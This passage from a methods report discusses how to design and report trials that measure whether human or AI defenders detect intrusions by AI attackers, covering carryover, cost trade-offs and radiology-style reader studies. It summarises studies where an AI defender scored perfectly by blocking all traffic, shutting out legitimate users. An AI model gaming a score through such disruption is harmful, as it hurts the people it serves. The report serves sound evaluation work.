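A 2025 cyber defence exercise described in *AEGIS* (2026) came close to this design. Six defending teams each faced three attack scenarios over three days. All the teams faced the same two scenarios written by people, plus a third generated by an AI system. Three teams received one AI-generated scenario and the other three received another. The researchers compared the scenarios by asking participants how believable, engaging and challenging they were, so the comparison concerns training value and doesn't show which attacks were harder to detect.

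### Balancing what defenders learn

Defenders will probably do better in the second round because they know the tools and the network by then. If everyone faces the AI system second, it will look easier to catch than it is. The usual remedy is to have half the defenders face the AI system first and the other half second.

In this example, defenders without practice would catch 68% of the AI system's alerts and 78% of the comparison attacker's. Practice adds 8 percentage points in the second round.

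| Order | Hit rate against the AI system | Hit rate against the comparison attacker | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system first | 68% | 86% | 18 points |
| Comparison attacker first | 76% | 78% | 2 points |

Neither group shows the true gap of 10 points, but the average of the two does.

Averaging doesn't work if defenders learn more from one attacker than from the other. Suppose facing the AI system first adds 12 points to the second round, while facing the comparison attacker first adds only 4. The gaps become 22 and 6 points, and their average is 14 instead of the true 10. Li and colleagues call this lasting influence a carryover effect. Some researchers test for it and use only the first round if they find it, but Li and colleagues warn that this gives biased results. It is better to design the trial so that carryover is small.

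A practice session would let defenders do some of their learning before the first round. Researchers can also use a different network in each round, so nobody benefits from remembering where the important servers are. One network may be harder to defend, so researchers should test each attacker on both. With two attackers, two networks and two possible orders, a balanced trial has four groups and needs at least four defenders.

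A long break between sessions helps less here than in medicine. In *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve*, Dendumrongsup, Plumb and colleagues (2014) reviewed 51 studies in which radiologists interpreted medical images, nearly always the same images more than once. About half left a gap between readings, and the median gap was four weeks. A month may be long enough to forget a particular scan, but a defender who has worked out an attacker's favourite trick will probably still remember it. Li and colleagues advise against crossover trials when the first treatment changes participants permanently, as a vaccine does. If one encounter with the AI system teaches defenders what to look for, separate groups with similar skills are the better choice.

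### More defenders or more runs?

Adding defenders makes a trial's average more precise than adding runs per defender does. But each new defender costs money to recruit and train, so the best plan usually gives each defender more than one run.

Let a defender cost D, whatever the number of runs, and let each run cost R. The defender's cost covers recruitment, training and testing, while a run's cost covers computing, the defender's pay for the session and resetting the network. With k defenders and r runs each, the total cost is k(D + rR), so a budget B pays for k = B/(D + rR) defenders. Substituting this into the earlier formula for the variance of a trial's average gives

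variance = (D + rR) × [σ²(defender) + σ²(run)/r] ÷ B.

Multiplying out the brackets leaves two terms that depend on r. One is R × σ²(defender) × r, which grows with the number of runs, and the other is D × σ²(run)/r, which shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal:

**best number of runs per defender = √[(D/R) × σ²(run)/σ²(defender)].**

The same rule appears in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, a guide to medical trials that assign whole groups, such as clinics, to a treatment. In an intrusion trial, each defender's runs form a group.

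Suppose a defender costs five times as much as a run and the intraclass correlation is 0.3, so that 30% of the variance comes from differences between defenders. The formula gives √(5 × 0.7/0.3) ≈ 3.4, or about three runs per defender. The table compares plans that each cost as much as 120 runs.

| Defenders | Runs each | Total runs | Equivalent independent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
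| 15 | 3 | 45 | 28 |
| 8 | 10 | 80 | 22 |
| 5 | 19 | 95 | 15 |
| 3 | 35 | 105 | 9 |

The plan with three defenders provides the least information, even though it has the most runs. Four runs per defender would be almost as good as three, but 35 is a poor use of money.

The best number of runs per defender depends on the outcome measured. If researchers record only whether a defender missed an entire intrusion, the intraclass correlation might be 0.03, as in the earlier example, and the formula gives about 13 runs each at the same cost ratio. *Digital N-of-1 Trials and their Application in Experimental Physiology* (2024) similarly recommends recruiting more people if results vary mainly between them, and studying fewer people for longer if results vary mainly within each person.

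Paired trials also need more runs per person, because pairing removes much of the variance between defenders. If defenders' results against the two attackers have a correlation of 0.7, and costs are the same as before, the best plan is for each defender to do about four runs against each attacker, or eight in total. *Optimal Sample Size Calculation in Cost-Effectiveness Longitudinal Cluster Randomized Trials* (2026) derives a similar square-root rule for trials in which whole groups switch treatments.

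The formula understates the value of recruiting more defenders when there are very few. It minimises the variance, but researchers also have to estimate that variance from their own defenders, so a 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors either side of the average with three defenders and 2.1 with fifteen. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* advises against trials with few groups. Avoiding them may be unrealistic for intrusion trials, but it is right to favour more defenders.

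### Testing defenders beforehand

If every defender first judges the same set of alerts, researchers can report each person's d′, c and speed. They can then see whether a poor result came from weak defenders or a strong attacker. The set should include hard alerts, since easy attacks hide differences between people.

The test needs enough attacks to measure d′ well. For a test with N_a attacks and N_h harmless alerts, a standard approximation is

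**variance of d′ ≈ H(1 − H)/(N_a × φ_H²) + F(1 − F)/(N_h × φ_F²),**

where H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and φ_H and φ_F are the heights of the standard normal curve at z(H) and z(F). For an analyst with a d′ of 1.5 and a neutral threshold, this simplifies to about 1.93/N_a + 1.93/N_h. The standard error of c is half that of d′.

How much error is acceptable depends on how much people differ. The Cry Wolf results imply a between-person SD in d′ of very roughly 0.7. Professionals may be more alike, so the last column uses half that value.

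| Attacks, with as many harmless alerts | Standard error of d′ | Standard error of c | Reliability of d′ if the SD is 0.7 | Reliability of d′ if the SD is 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| 25 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| 50 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.93 | 0.76 |

A test with about 25 attacks is enough to roughly sort a varied group of defenders, and one with 50 gives a usable score for each defender. A group of similar professionals might need 100 attacks. At 30 seconds per alert, the average in Cole's study, a test with 50 attacks and 50 harmless alerts takes 50 minutes.

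A more realistic mix of 25 attacks among 250 alerts gives a standard error of about 0.29 for d′, almost the same as 50 attacks and 50 benign alerts, but the test takes over two hours. The extra time is probably worthwhile if researchers want to measure c, the response threshold, because it can shift when attacks are rare.

Researchers can also use the test scores to adjust the trial's result. If defenders' scores have a correlation of 0.6 with their performance in the trial, the adjustment removes 36% of the variance between defenders, which helps about as much as increasing the number of defenders from four to six. Researchers need scores from a wider group of analysts to make this adjustment, so they could give the test to 40 analysts and invite ten of them to take part in the trial.

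With very few defenders, adjusting for test scores can make the estimate less precise, because researchers must also estimate how strongly the scores predict trial results. With four defenders and an SD of 0.18, the 95% interval for the average hit rate is about ±0.29 without adjustment and ±0.31 with it. With ten defenders, adjustment narrows the interval from ±0.13 to about ±0.11. A small trial should therefore report the scores and leave the result unadjusted, unless earlier data show how well the test predicts performance.

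Nobody seems to have measured how well a triage test predicts performance in an intrusion trial. Defenders in a trial may also have to connect several alerts and contain the attacker, which a triage test doesn't measure. Planting attacks among the alerts that defenders handle at work, as in Rosso and colleagues' method, would be closer to the real task but slower.

### Treating defenders and scenarios as samples

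Radiology has dealt with a very similar problem for decades. When researchers compare two kinds of scan, the result depends on which radiologists and patients they include. In a multi-reader, multi-case study, several radiologists ("readers") usually interpret both kinds of scan for the same set of patients ("cases"). The analysis treats readers and cases as samples from larger populations. In an intrusion trial, the readers would be defenders, the cases would be intrusion scenarios, and the two kinds of scan would be the two attackers.

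*Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* (Hillis and Schartz, 2018) describes the most widely used model. In this model, a reader's score is the sum of an overall average, the effect of the scan, the reader's general ability, their strength or weakness with that scan, and an error. Errors are correlated because all readers see the same patients, and a hard case is likely to be hard for everyone. The model works for hit rates, false-alarm rates, and the area under the ROC curve.

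Hillis and Schartz's worked example shows how much having only a few readers can limit a study. It uses data from five radiologists who looked for tears in the aorta on two kinds of magnetic resonance image from 114 patients. Hillis and Schartz calculated how many patients a new study would need for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 in the area under the curve. Six readers would need 170 patients and five would need 213. With three readers, even 2,000 patients would not be enough. Extra patients can't average out the differences in how well individual readers use each kind of image, just as extra runs can't average out differences between defenders.

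Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, for a study that aims to generalise to other readers. A study with fewer should treat its readers as fixed, which means its conclusions apply only to them. Treating readers as fixed requires far fewer cases and can be a sensible first step.

Radiology studies are often small too. The 51 studies that Dendumrongsup and colleagues reviewed had between 2 and 258 readers, with a median of 6, and 69% had fewer than 10. Among more recent studies, *Enhancing Radiologist Efficiency with AI* had three readers and *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* had 22. A trial with six defenders would be normal by radiology's standards, though a radiologist can read a hundred cases in the time a defender spends on a few intrusions.

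The shortage of scenarios may be an even bigger problem for intrusion trials. Many use a single network, so their results may not hold on others. Suppose hit rates vary with an SD of 0.15 between networks and 0.18 between defenders. If we ignore luck and any tendency for particular defenders to do well on particular networks, the average hit rate has a standard error of about 0.16 with 20 defenders on one network, and about 0.10 with five defenders who each defend the same five networks.

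Every radiologist in a trial can read the same scan, but in an intrusion trial an AI attacker reacts to what each defender does, so no two defenders face quite the same attack. Researchers could record an AI system's attack and replay it to every defender, which would make detection scores easier to compare. But a recorded attack can't change course when someone blocks it, so a replay doesn't show whether defenders could have stopped the attack.

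*Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States*, a paper on how the US Food and Drug Administration reviews medical AI, adds that a study's readers and cases should represent the people and patients its conclusions are about. It also notes that studies often include more diseased cases than a clinic would see. This makes comparisons more precise, but the scores no longer show how well doctors perform in ordinary practice. A trial with an intrusion in every session has the same limitation.

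### AI systems as defenders

An AI defender is cheap and available at any hour. Researchers can use the same model with the same instructions in a hundred runs, and another laboratory can use it too. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, published in April 2026 by the security company Alias Robotics and its partners, tested this approach. The attacker was Claude Opus 4.6, and the defender was either another copy of it or alias2-mini, a smaller model that Alias Robotics developed.

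The researchers measured the attacker's success by how many machines it controlled or how many "flags" (pieces of planted data) it captured. They report that AI defenders reduced this success to between 0 and 55%. The 55% figure seems to come from an enterprise network, where the attacker took 6 machines with a defender present and 11 without one. But the range leaves out several less successful defences.

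| Network | Defence | Attacker's result without a defender | Attacker's result with a defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | One agent on one machine | 6 of 6 flags | 4 of 6 flags |
| 6 machines | One agent controlling every machine | 6 of 6 flags | 0 |
| 30 machines | One agent on one machine | 20 of 30 flags | 18 to 21 flags |
| 30 machines | One agent controlling every machine | 20 of 30 flags | 0 |
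| Enterprise network | Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 of 13 machines | 6 machines |
| Enterprise network | alias2-mini | 11 of 13 machines | 11 machines |
| Healthcare provider and government agency | Either model | 16 machines | 0 |

The defenders' complete victory on the 30-machine network is less impressive because they blocked traffic so broadly that neither the attacker nor legitimate users could reach any server. The score counted only flags, so the defenders lost no points for this. In the Swedish experiment, which penalised disruption, a defender that reacted to everything did worse than no defender at all.

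The results on the enterprise network and on the healthcare and government network rest on one defended run per defender model. In another undefended session on the enterprise network, the attacker also took only six machines, partly because some workstations crashed. The apparent benefit of Claude Opus 4.6 as a defender therefore depends on comparing it with the attacker's better undefended session, although the defended attack did take three times as long. On the healthcare and government network, alias2-mini put its firewall rules on its own machine by mistake, and the network's existing protections kept the attacker out. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* concludes that researchers need repeated runs because an AI defender's behaviour varies between runs.

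In June, a follow-up, *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026), reused both networks and the same two defender models. The researchers told the attacker to imitate each of five well-known hacking groups, and ran each imitation against both defenders on both networks, for a total of 20 runs.

On the enterprise network, the attacker won all ten runs, but it took an average of 4.6 machines when Claude Opus 4.6 was defending and 9.8 when alias2-mini was. Pairing the runs by hacking group gives an average difference of 5.2 machines, with a 95% interval of about 2.0 to 8.4. The number also varied widely between runs with the same defender, from 2 to 8 machines for Claude Opus 4.6. On the other network, the attacker took no machines in nine runs and two in the tenth, after the defender's session had ended.

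Whether the attacker won therefore depended on the network, not on the defender model. Balassone and colleagues attribute this mainly to the strict separation between parts of the second network, but they tested only two networks, so other differences between them could also be responsible. Anyone who tested only one network would have concluded that AI defenders either always fail or almost always succeed.

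Using an AI defender removes differences between people but introduces differences between models. A hundred runs against one model are like a hundred runs against one person. They can show precisely how well an attacker does against that model, but not against AI defenders in general.

AI defenders may also make different mistakes from human teams. In the first study, alias2-mini noticed the attacker on the enterprise network within about 20 minutes, while Claude Opus 4.6 took about two hours. But alias2-mini locked itself out of its machine by changing a login setting. In the second study, detection took from eight minutes to more than two hours, and in some runs the defender never noticed the attack. Human teams vary too, but nobody has tested people on these networks under the same conditions, so it is unclear whether people would miss the same attacks. The defenders had a 30-minute head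 start and administrator passwords, and the attacker was noisy even when told to be stealthy.

Researchers who want to track attackers' progress need to keep the defender the same, because if both sides improve, a steady score could hide a large increase in the attacker's ability. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* instead presents improving defenders as an advantage, because they will keep the test difficult as attackers improve. Both studies used a model from February 2026, and newer models have since beaten much harder ranges, so the figures are already a poor guide to how well current models would attack or defend.

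Keeping a defence the same can be difficult when it includes commercial software. In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Prinos and Brush (2026) ran automated attacks on a practice network protected by Microsoft Defender XDR, which can block suspicious activity automatically. Between two baseline tests run two days apart with the same settings, the number of automatic blocks rose from 111 to 991 because alerts left over from earlier runs had made the software treat some machines as high-risk. They began clearing old alerts between runs, but some drift remained. They also compared two AI defenders in pairs that started from the same baseline test, which is a sensible precaution for any trial with an automated defence.

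For now, AI defenders are most useful for comparing many attackers cheaply under similar conditions. A smaller trial could then test whether human defenders find the same attackers difficult. If they don't, the AI defenders are a poor substitute for people, even if their results are consistent.

### Typical defenders or the best available?

Researchers also have to decide whether to recruit typical defenders or the best they can find. Typical defenders are the natural choice for estimating how often an AI system would get past ordinary organisations. Medical researchers usually prefer typical participants. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* lists the use of readers typical of clinical practice as an uncontroversial feature of a good study. Some AI researchers also favour representative samples. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes comparing AI systems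 with a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school.

A trial might use the best defenders to find out whether good defence is enough to stop the AI system. If they succeed, other organisations may be able to protect themselves through better hiring, training or tools. If they fail, better staff alone probably won't solve the problem. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of AI systems' ability to plan research, takes this approach. It recruited 24 experts, had at least two attempt each task and used the best attempt as the standard for the AI system to beat.

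A trial can mislead people who want to know about defenders with a different level of skill from those tested. If an elite team stops the AI system, that doesn't show that a small hospital is safe, especially since attackers can look for weak targets. The system might also beat inexperienced defenders in a trial but be unable to break into a well-guarded power company.

The skill of the best available defender also depends on how many people the researchers test. If d′ averages 1.5 with an SD of 0.7, the best of two people will average about 1.9, the best of five about 2.3 and the best of ten about 2.6. Picking the top scorer from the trial itself also rewards luck. It is better to select strong defenders using an earlier test and then count all their results in the trial.

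A trial with only three or four people can't estimate ordinary risk with any precision, so it is probably better off with strong defenders. If three excellent defenders each face one intrusion and all miss it, the 95% interval for the miss rate among similar defenders starts at about 29%, which would be a serious warning. With 15 or more defenders, researchers could recruit across the whole range of skill and estimate how the risk changes with d′, which would help answer both questions.

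### What a trial report should disclose

Reporting standards from other fields cover much of what readers need to know. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI systems' chemical and biological capabilities, asks for the number of human participants, their qualifications, how researchers recruited them and any likely sampling bias. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials* asks for the order of treatments, the length of each period and any break, whether the same people took part throughout, and how the researchers considered carryover. An intrusion trial should report these and some further details:

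- **Defenders:** the number of people and independent teams, the number of runs each completed, and each person's d′, c and speed on a common test, with the number of alerts in that test.
- **Working conditions:** what defenders knew about the attack, how they were paid, which tools and AI assistants they could use, and what they could do to stop an attacker.
- **Attacker:** the exact AI model, its instructions, its computing budget and whether it had a reason to avoid detection.
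- **AI defenders:** the model version, instructions, access and head start, and how the researchers reset the network between runs.
- **Outcomes:** false alarms and disruption as well as detections, the number of attacks that nobody detected, and any runs that the researchers excluded because of technical faults.
- **Scope:** whether the interval around the result allows for differences between defenders, between scenarios or both.

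Hillis and Schartz complain that studies too often leave out the last of these, so readers can't tell how widely the conclusions apply.

Publishing the results of individual runs is just as important. Li and colleagues found that 60 of 83 crossover trials of eye treatments presented their results as though separate groups had received each treatment. Only 19 gave a measure of precision that accounted for the pairing, and only four published individual results. An intrusion trial with six defenders and eight runs each has 48 results, which would fit in a one-page table showing each run's defender, attacker, network, order and outcome.
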